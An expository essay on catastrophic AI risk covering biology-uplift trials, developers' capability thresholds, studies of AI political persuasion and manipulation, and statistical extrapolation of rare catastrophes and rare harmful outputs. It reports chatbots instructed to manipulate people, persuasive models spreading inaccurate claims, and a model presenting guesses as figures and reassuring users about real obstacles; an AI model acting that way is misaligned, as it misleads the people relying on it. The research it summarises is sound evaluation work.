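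How much difference better advice would make depends on how hard the hands-on work is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on lab inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest forms require only basic skills. In the trial, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. That result supports the argument, but the low success rate for the full sequence is evidence against it.

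Automation could lower the skill barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment. People still built the laboratory, stocked it and fixed some of its faults, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show that a novice could use the laboratory for anything dangerous.

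### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

AI systems had passed a well-known virology test before the trial began. According to a post by one of the trial's authors for the evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the AI group could use o3, but they completed the core sequence no more often than the others.

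This is partly because the test and the trial measured different things. A test score reflects the model's answers to questions that experts wrote. In the trial, a novice had to think of the question, judge the answer and carry it out by hand. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does.

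A second trial, done on a computer, helps to separate these causes. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. AI therefore helped novices a great deal when the task ended with an answer on a screen. But the models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

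Long procedures are also difficult because one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. Someone who gets each step of a 20-step procedure right 90% of the time completes all 20 only about 12% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Repeated attempts reduce this effect but do not remove it. A model could therefore get much better at answering individual questions while hardly anyone using it finished the procedure, and a further small improvement could then raise the completion rate sharply.

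METR's post warns that trials might also underestimate the danger, since participants may need more than eight weeks to learn to use AI well. Trials are also slow and expensive. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. The post proposes running one about every six months as a check on the quicker tests, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary.

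### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before such a trial could finish. Several use capability thresholds, levels of measured AI ability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use an existing type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, if it could give a well-funded team help that would otherwise have to come from one of the world's few leading specialists.

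Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model in September, treats the model as having reached the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one. In the *System Card* for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model had passed the known-weapons threshold, and that it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Treating Opus 5.5 as having reached that threshold is therefore compatible with the Active Site result, which in any case concerned much older models.

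Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, against an expert average of 0.221, but the older Mythos 5 scored 0.59. All the recent models score so far above the experts that the test no longer helps much in telling which is more dangerous. Anthropic also doubts that a high score on a DNA design test means the design would work in a living system, so it plans to retire that test.

For the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic relies more on expert judgment. Biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Three chemistry experts disagreed widely, and one gave it zero. The model produced few original ideas, presented guesses as figures and reassured users about real obstacles. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. This gives experts an advantage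 that a study of novices cannot measure.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either. It released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement and quoted some of the evidence. In a planning exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

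Mowshowitz doubted that this method would give warning of a sudden increase in risk. Each new model does a little better, and Anthropic decides each time that the gain is not enough. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Mythos 5.1 stayed below the threshold mostly because of errors of judgement, which a skilled user or a better tool might correct without changing the model.

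Mowshowitz has also criticised the threshold. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic changed its novel-weapons definition from giving attackers significant help to replacing scarce expertise. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he called the new version strictly harder to reach and rejected its assumption that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters. He wants Anthropic to say what results would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold, without which outsiders can't tell how close it came.

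## Persuasion: from shifted opinions to political control

Mass persuasion is the third main continuum risk. It ranges from a chatbot changing someone's mind about a tax or a candidate to one government, party or company shaping a whole population's opinions well enough to take power and keep it. Researchers can study individual persuasion more directly than biological misuse, because they can safely let an AI system argue with thousands of volunteers. They have found that a single conversation often changes opinions, but nobody has measured how millions of such conversations would affect a country.

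### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some of them then talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while a control group has no such conversation, and everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so if the chatbot group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 8 points. That effect could come from small shifts in everyone or large shifts in a few people, and someone who moves from 20 to 28 still disagrees with the statement.

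*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reported three experiments of this kind, covering 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to rely on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, a relative gain of 27%.

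Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text, could raise persuasiveness by up to 51%. In the most successful method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would be most convincing, and the chatbot sent that one. This method raised the persuasiveness of a small, publicly downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

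Model size mattered less. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to each person.

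The models persuaded largely by making many checkable claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the share for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to rely on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with every persuasive feature would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

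A companion study in *Nature* tested chatbots on voters before real elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris two months before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding the attempt.

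### Chatbots against advertisements and human experts

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) consider realistic an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Vote choices and ratings from 0 to 100 are different measures, so a fair comparison has to measure both kinds of persuasion in the same way.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, came closer to this. They tested seven models on 19,145 people and measured the change in the share who supported a policy. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, a conversation with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. That comparison included only four of the seven models, because the second experiment had no video. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left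 the video blank, so the researchers took a figure for the video's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for AI. The videos lasted a minute at most, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

Unlike the *Science* experiments, this study found no overall benefit from telling models to rely on facts. The instruction helped Anthropic's Claude models but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. The 27% gain may therefore not carry over to newer models.

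AI can also persuade people more effectively than skilled humans can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for hours and earned bonuses for success. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test with real money, people who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, while those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

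AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to the length and pace of human messages. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

### Manipulation and "success rates"

Manipulation differs from persuading someone with evidence because it bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for instance by provoking guilt or inventing a deadline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often a model manipulates and how well the manipulation works. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, others talked to a model that had a hidden goal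 but instructions not to deceive, and a control group read information cards.

In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act, and both did better than the cards on most measures. In finance and health, the openly manipulative model did better on some measures, so the tactics sometimes help. But how often a model manipulates is a poor guide to how much it influences people, and a model that rarely manipulates can still be very persuasive.

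*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives much higher figures, with "successful persuasion rates" of 82% to 99% for ten models. Those rates count every conversation in which the target's opinion moved in the intended direction, however slightly. If 99 people out of 100 each moved by one point, the success rate would be 99% and the average shift about one point.

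The target was also another AI model, not a person. How easily a model changes its stated opinion depends on its training. When Liu and colleagues trained one target model to resist persuasion, its average shift fell by 62%. A high rate may therefore be due as much to a compliant target as to a powerful persuader.

| Study | Target | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | people in the UK | points on a 0–100 scale, against a control group | 8.3 to 10.6, depending on instructions |
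| *Nature* study, US experiment | likely Trump voters | points towards Harris on a 0–100 scale | 3.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | people discussing US policy | change in the share who take the chatbot's side | 13.6 to 20.3 percentage points |
| Liu and colleagues | another AI model | share of conversations with any shift in the intended direction | 82% to 99% |

### From one conversation to a whole electorate

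Effects like these could bring about lasting political control only if the persuader reached much of the population and the effects either lasted or could be renewed by repetition. One actor would also have to control the means of persuasion, and opponents would have to be unable to respond effectively.

A rough calculation shows how much a chatbot's effect on an election depends on how many voters it reaches and how long the effect lasts. In a hypothetical country with 50 million voters, suppose a campaign's chatbot wins over 4% of the people who talk to it. If every voter talked to it the day before an election, the campaign would gain 2 million votes. If only 5% did, and only 14% of the effect remained on election day, the campaign would gain 14,000. That could decide a very close election, but it falls far short of control of a country.

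An ordinary campaign would struggle to get many people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. The participants in these experiments were paid, and the conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long with a party's chatbot by choice. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with the public, but most recipients can ignore them. The companies behind general-purpose chatbots would not have to attract an audience, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to their products every week, sometimes about politics. If a company tilted its chatbot's answers subtly enough to escape notice, though, the effect would probably be weaker than that of the open advocacy in the experiments.

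The effects fade but do not vanish. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, about 14% of its original size. The 95% interval ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the lasting part could be very small. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on charitable giving.

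Repetition might make up for the fading. If the 1.9 points left by each conversation added up, twelve conversations would move the average person by about 23 points. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. A smaller total seems likely, because later conversations may repeat the same arguments and people who have already been persuaded have less room to move. But an assistant that people use daily could return to a subject far more often than any canvasser.

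Most of the experiments also gave people only one side of the argument. In a real campaign, both sides could use AI, and much of the effect might cancel out. The small downloadable model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o suggests that persuasive AI will be hard to monopolise. However, people do not seem to defend themselves well without a rival's help. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

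The conditions are also linked. An actor who controlled the assistants that most of a population used would gain reach, repetition and weaker opposition all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access, suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Estimating the chance of each condition separately and multiplying the results would therefore be a mistake, because it treats the conditions as independent.

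This makes a state with one approved assistant and no free press more worrying than an election with several competing chatbots. But such a state already has propaganda, censorship and police, so it is hard to know how much AI would add. In a democracy, a party that won an election through persuasion would still face courts, rival parties and later elections. Political control requires defeating or capturing those institutions, and none of the experiments provides evidence about that step.

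### Harm without a countable event

If mass persuasion did end in political control, analysts might have no single event to count. An election result, for example, would not show that chatbots had swayed a few thousand votes. Over several years, people might come to rely on one source, stop hearing other views and accept restrictions they would once have opposed. This would be an accumulative risk, because each conversation would do little harm.

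Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that AI safety work tends to miss harms of this kind. In what they call "trajectory neglect", assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. They give three reasons. First, a gradual change in someone's judgement leaves no dangerous answer for a reviewer to inspect. Second, the cause of the change is hard to establish, since loneliness, for example, may lead someone to use a chatbot more rather than result from using it. Third, the change is harder to measure than an output, because researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average may hide harm to one group.

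Li and colleagues' main comparison is with social media, where every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows someone only one point of view. A chatbot could have a stronger effect, because it can write a new answer to each objection and may remember what a person said weeks earlier. They present this as a hypothesis and do not claim that repeated use is usually harmful, or that accumulating harms are as severe as existential ones.

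The evidence so far is mixed, and it concerns personal life more than politics. One experiment found that three weeks with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. Another followed people for four weeks and found no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation that the researchers assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the heavy use may not have been the cause.

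Li and colleagues are right that a test of single replies cannot show that years of use are safe, but this does not mean that a hidden harm exists. The claim that one exists would be hard to refute if every failure to find it were taken as a sign that researchers had neglected it. The studies they propose would help settle the question. Researchers could vary one feature, such as the chatbot's memory, and follow people well beyond a single session. For political persuasion, they could also measure whether people still seek out opposing views.

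### Company rules on persuasion

In 2025 two leading developers moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. Persuasion had been one of four tracked categories in the first version of the framework, published in December 2023. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

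The revised framework reserves its tracked categories for risks that meet several criteria, one of which is that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. A slow change in public opinion is not instantaneous, and proving in advance that it is irreversible would be difficult. The criteria therefore suit a cyberattack or an epidemic better than a harm that accumulates. OpenAI's limits on how its own services are used also have no effect on people who train a downloaded model to persuade.

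Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the new capability threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be likely to result. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. The study by Akbulut and colleagues describes the methods behind that assessment more fully.

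Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act also requires harm, banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes, such as a petition or a bonus of a few pounds. They also measured the effects right after a single conversation, which leaves out the months of repeated use that political control would probably require.

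## Estimating rare catastrophes from the frequency of small events

Records of cyberattacks, terrorism and war contain many small events and very few enormous ones. A statistician can fit a curve to the sizes of the recorded events and extend it to estimate the probability of larger ones. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest recorded event, which nobody can confirm from the records.

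### From a list of losses to a return period

The analyst starts by choosing a cut-off size, m, and setting aside every smaller event, because real data rarely follow a power law all the way down. Above the cut-off, a power law gives the exceedance probability as

P(X > x) = (x / m)^(−z)

Here X is the size of an event and z is the tail exponent, which sets how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Events ten times larger are ten times rarer when z is 1 but only about three times rarer when z is 0.5, so a smaller z means a heavier tail.

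Multiplying this probability by the yearly number of events above the cut-off gives the expected number of events larger than x per year. The return period, which is the average number of years between such events, is one divided by that number.

Suppose a country has 20 cyberattacks a year that cost more than $1 million, and z is 1. One in 1,000 of these attacks will cost at least $1 billion, which is 1,000 times the cut-off, so the country can expect one every 50 years. If z were 0.8, it could expect one about every 13 years. For attacks that cost at least $1 trillion, the interval is 50,000 years if z is 1 and about 3,200 years if z is 0.8. A modest error in z therefore changes the estimate fourfold at $1 billion and sixteenfold at $1 trillion.

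Many papers report a different exponent, usually written α, for the probability density, which describes how likely an event is to have a size close to x. The density is the rate at which the exceedance probability falls as x grows. Since the exceedance probability is proportional to x^(−z), the density is proportional to x^(−(z+1)), so α = z + 1. Someone who mistook α for z when extrapolating to events ten times larger would underestimate their frequency by a factor of ten.

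To estimate the exponent, researchers long plotted the data on logarithmic axes and drew a straight line through the points. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed how badly this can fail. On artificial data with a true α of 2.5, some line-fitting methods gave values between 1.2 and 1.5. They recommend maximum likelihood instead, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n events above the cut-off, it gives

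z = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

The standard error, the typical size of the random error in this estimate, is about z divided by the square root of n. With 100 events and a z of 0.74, it is about 0.07.

The cut-off also has to be estimated from the data. Setting it too low includes small events that follow some other pattern, and setting it too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible cut-off and keep the one that gives the fitted curve closest to the data. In a deliberately difficult test, they needed about 1,000 events above the cut-off to locate it well.

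### Does a power law fit?

Any set of losses has a best-fitting power law, even if the fit is poor. To test the fit, Clauset and colleagues generate thousands of artificial datasets from the fitted law, fit a new power law to each, and count how many fit their new law worse than the real data fit the original one. They reject the power law if 10% or fewer do.

Passing this test means little when the sample is small. With 100 events or fewer, data from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, usually passed too. A further test compares how probable the data are under each of two candidate curves, but there are often too few events to choose between them.

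Two curves that fit the data equally well can give very different probabilities for events far outside it. For example, if a power law with a z of 0.74 and a lognormal agree exactly at 10 and 100 times the cut-off, the power law's probability is about twice the lognormal's at 1,000 times the cut-off, ten times at 10,000, and about a hundred times at 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to avoid assuming a power law at the start. For most familiar distributions, events above a high enough threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

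P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

σ sets the scale and γ sets the shape. If γ is positive, the far tail behaves like a power law with z = 1/γ. If γ is zero, the probability of large events falls exponentially with size, and if γ is negative, event size has a maximum. The analyst estimates γ from the data instead of assuming one of these cases in advance.

Raising the threshold u improves the approximation but leaves fewer usable events, which is the same compromise as with the cut-off. The theory also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, call the theory's assumptions mild, but point out that no method can guarantee anything about a region without data unless it makes some assumption. The assumption about the tail would fail if a new mechanism took over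 at large sizes, as when a disease begins to spread from person to person.

### Cyber losses from insurance claims

Henderson and colleagues applied these methods to cyberattacks. Johansmeyer's list of 24 catastrophes was too short for a reliable fit, so they added smaller events. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that hit at least two organisations, and found more than 150, linked to over 5,000 claims. They checked 600 of the model's labels by hand and found four mistakes.

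Event size was measured by the number of insured victims, adjusted for the number of claims available each year. Claims are a poor guide to the full economic loss because insurers don't cover losses below the deductible or above the policy limit.

The power law passed the test, with 52% of the artificial datasets fitting worse than the real one. The density exponent was 1.74, so z was 0.74 and events ten times larger were about 5.5 times rarer. (One equation in the paper has −1.74 where it should have −0.74, but the result beside it is correct.) Henderson and colleagues then refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of their data and averaged the return periods. They expressed sizes as multiples of the largest event, the MOVEit attack, and rounded its cost up to $2 billion for the extrapolation.

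| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss if MOVEit cost $2 billion | Mean return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
| 250 | $500 billion | 474 years | 1,904 years |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years |

The last return period looks too short. An event four times larger than the one in the row above should take about 2.8 times as long to recur, or around 1,300 years.

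From the second row down, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Return periods cannot be negative, so a few resamples probably gave extremely long ones and raised the average. Averaging return periods in this way can understate the yearly chance of a disaster. If two equally credible fits give return periods of 50 and 1,000 years, their average is 525 years. But the yearly chances are 2% and 0.1%, which average about 1%, or one event every 95 years. A $200 billion event could therefore be considerably more likely than a return period of 206 years suggests.

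Other features of the study make its estimate more pessimistic. A lognormal and a power law that bends downwards at large sizes both fitted slightly better on average than the pure power law, though neither difference was statistically significant. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst-case bound. That is a reasonable choice for an insurer, but it makes 206 years the most pessimistic of three plausible estimates. All three assume that the future resembles 2020–2024.

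The longer record of catastrophes does not match the fit well. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine events since 1998 cost at least ten times as much, whereas the fit implies about one such event. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses came before 2005, and that only one event since then has cost ten times as much as the CrowdStrike outage. They may be right, because the early loss figures are weak. But if attacks did change after 2004, they could change again, and that change could not be predicted from five years of claims.

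### Whether small or large events dominate the expected loss

Henderson and colleagues conclude that cyber risk is more insurable than many people fear. They argue that a $200 billion loss every two centuries would be manageable, since five natural disasters in the past 20 years have each cost more than $100 billion. However, they do not calculate the average yearly loss, and their exponent makes that average problematic.

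If possible losses are divided into bands, each covering losses ten times larger than the one below, events become 10^z times rarer with each step up. Each band therefore contributes 10^(1−z) times as much to the expected loss as the band below. If z is above 1, each band contributes less than the one below, and small events account for most of the expected loss. If z is below 1, each band contributes more, and the largest events account for most of it. If z is exactly 1, all bands contribute equally.

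With a z of 0.74, each tenfold band of losses adds about 1.8 times as much to the average annual loss as the band below it. If one MOVEit-sized event occurs every 4.2 years, losses between $2 billion and $20 billion average about $1.1 billion a year, those between $20 billion and $200 billion average $2.0 billion, and those between $200 billion and $2 trillion average $3.7 billion. More than half of the expected loss across these three bands therefore comes from events larger than any on record. Each further band would add still more, so without an upper limit on losses, the average is infinite.

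No real loss is infinite, so the curve must bend somewhere, and the expected loss depends on where it bends. If no event could exceed $2 trillion, the total expected loss would be about $6.8 billion a year. A limit of $20 trillion would roughly double that figure.

The exponent also describes numbers of victims rather than dollars. If an event's total loss is proportional to the number of victims raised to the power b, the exponent for losses is z/b. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger, which suggests that b is below 1. A b of 0.8 would raise the exponent from 0.74 to about 0.93. A b of 0.7 would raise it above 1, and losses from small events would dominate. The study's data are not enough to determine b.

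The exponent can differ widely within one subject, such as terrorism. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) analysed attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2006. For deaths in all attacks, they found an α of 2.38, which gives a z of 1.38. For chemical and biological attacks, α was only 1.5, so z was 0.5. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) estimated a z of about 0.67 for wars, which also have a heavy tail.

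| Hazard | What the sizes count | z | Events ten times larger are rarer by | Expected harm in each band, compared with the band below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber events | insured victims | 0.74 | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| All terrorist attacks | deaths | 1.38 | 24 times | 0.4 times |
| Chemical and biological attacks | deaths plus injuries | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Wars | deaths | 0.67 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

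The record for all terrorism best shows the method's value. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people by the database's count, and many people regarded it as unlike any earlier attack. The fitted curve implies about 0.3 attacks of that size over the 38 years, or roughly a one in four chance of at least one. Leaving the attack out of the data hardly changes this, because the formula for z uses logarithms. By contrast, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch adapted a standard model of where terrorism occurs to predict deaths per attack, and its largest prediction was below ten.

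They infer that large attacks need no special explanation, because a single distribution fits both small and large ones. The fit alone can't support that inference, since unrelated processes can add up to one smooth curve. A later paper, *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), notes that the power law still held when researchers separated attacks by weapon or by the target country's level of development, but not when they separated them by region or tactic.

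### From 19 attacks to human extinction

The exponent of 0.5 has been surprisingly influential in debates about biological risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used it in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* to estimate the chance that a biological attack would lead to human extinction. They called the method naive and offered the result only as a rough order of magnitude.

They calculated the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people as (5 billion)^(−0.5), which is 0.000014, or about one in 71,000. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction. Multiplying these gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year.

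A parallel calculation for war used a z of 0.41. It assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons caused the deaths in a war of that size, and again a 10% chance of extinction. This gave an extinction risk of 0.5 in a million per year.

The exponent, z, is the weakest part of the first calculation because it is estimated from only 19 attacks, with a standard error of about 0.2. An attack that kills 5 billion people becomes 87 times less likely if z is raised to 0.7 and 87 times more likely if it is lowered to 0.3. The average of these two probabilities and the central estimate is almost 30 times the central estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie are therefore right that uncertainty is no reason for comfort, though nearly all of that average comes from the estimate with z at 0.3.

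The 19 attacks are also a poor match for the question. About 96% of the casualties came from the Tokyo subway attack, which was chemical, and Clauset, Young and Gleditsch note that its recorded total of 5,012 is too high. Only 13 people died in Tokyo. The exponent was fitted to injuries and deaths combined, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie used it to answer a question about deaths.

The assumption of one attack a year seems too high. The power law starts at one victim, so the count should leave out attacks without victims. But the assumption draws on a list of 24 biological crimes and 42 incidents of biological terrorism, many of them hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Only two of the 66 killed anyone, or about one fatal attack every 16 years.

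In the war calculation, the cut-off causes an error in the opposite direction. The formula (5 billion)^(−0.41) treats the smallest war as one that kills a single person, but lists of wars usually leave out minor conflicts. If the smallest war on the list killed 1,000 people, the chance of 5 billion deaths would be 17 times higher.

The 10% chance of extinction is a guess with no data behind it. That guess could make the answer far more than ten times too high, but at most ten times too low, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

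The remaining assumption is that the curve continues from about 5,000 casualties to 5 billion deaths, a million times the size of the largest attack in the data. Most past attackers used agents that rarely or never spread from person to person, so their attacks provide little evidence of how likely such an event is. The true chance could be well above or below the curve.

The calculation also assumes that attackers' abilities stay the same. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models omit what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build. Insurers have the same problem with AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents change too fast for models built on past losses.

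The paper's two other methods show how wide the uncertainty is. An informal survey of conference participants implied a yearly chance about 150 times higher than the power-law estimate, while the low end of a calculation based on dangerous pathogen research was nearly 90 times lower than that estimate. The power-law estimate is better viewed as a third guess than as a historical measurement that could be used to choose between the other two.

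### Correcting for a finite maximum

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to deaths in 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015. The shape parameter γ was about 1.5, or 1.6 when they scaled past deaths up to today's population. Any value above 1 implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war or an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. They then developed a correction that accounts for this limit.

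Their solution is to stretch the scale before fitting the curve. If L is the smallest size they include and H is the world's population, they replace each death toll Y with

L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

This stretching barely changes most events. With a population of 7.2 billion, a war's death toll of 72 million becomes about 72.4 million. A toll of 3.6 billion, half of humanity, becomes about 5 billion, and as the toll approaches the whole population, the stretched value grows without limit. An unbounded curve can therefore fit the stretched data. Converting that curve back gives a distribution that stops at 7.2 billion and has a finite average.

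Conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, average 17.7 million deaths in the historical record. The corrected average is about twice that, 36.9 million, because a limited record is likely to miss the largest events. With other cut-offs, the corrected average was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded one. Raising the maximum possible death toll to 9 billion increased the corrected average by only about a tenth.

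The correction makes the average finite, but it changes the chance of a particular catastrophe only a little. Applied to the estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, it would lower the chance of more than 5 billion deaths by about a quarter, which is very small compared with the uncertainty in z. The correction also does not test whether the curve holds between the deadliest known conflict, which killed about 19% of the world's population, and the maximum.

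Cirillo and Taleb use the same data to warn against taking comfort from quiet periods. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average. If they happen at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is slightly better than even. Such a gap would therefore be weak evidence that these wars had become rarer, and a few years without an AI-related catastrophe are even weaker evidence that the risk of one is low.

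### Forecasting rare AI outputs

Developers trying to learn how an AI model might fail have the same problem on a shorter timescale. They may test the model on a few thousand requests, while users later send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict the worst case in a large deployment from a small test.

They first measured the probability, p, that each request would produce a harmful answer. A model that refuses a request once may still answer it one time in a million, so p is more informative than a single refusal. They converted each p into a score, −log(−log p), took the ten highest scores in the test, and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer requests. On this scale, the method assumes a generalised Pareto distribution with γ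 = 0.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 10^(−8) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^(−4) chance. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts that it will halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a one in 100 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a one in ten chance. A model that looked safe in testing could therefore fail regularly after release, even if it hadn't changed.

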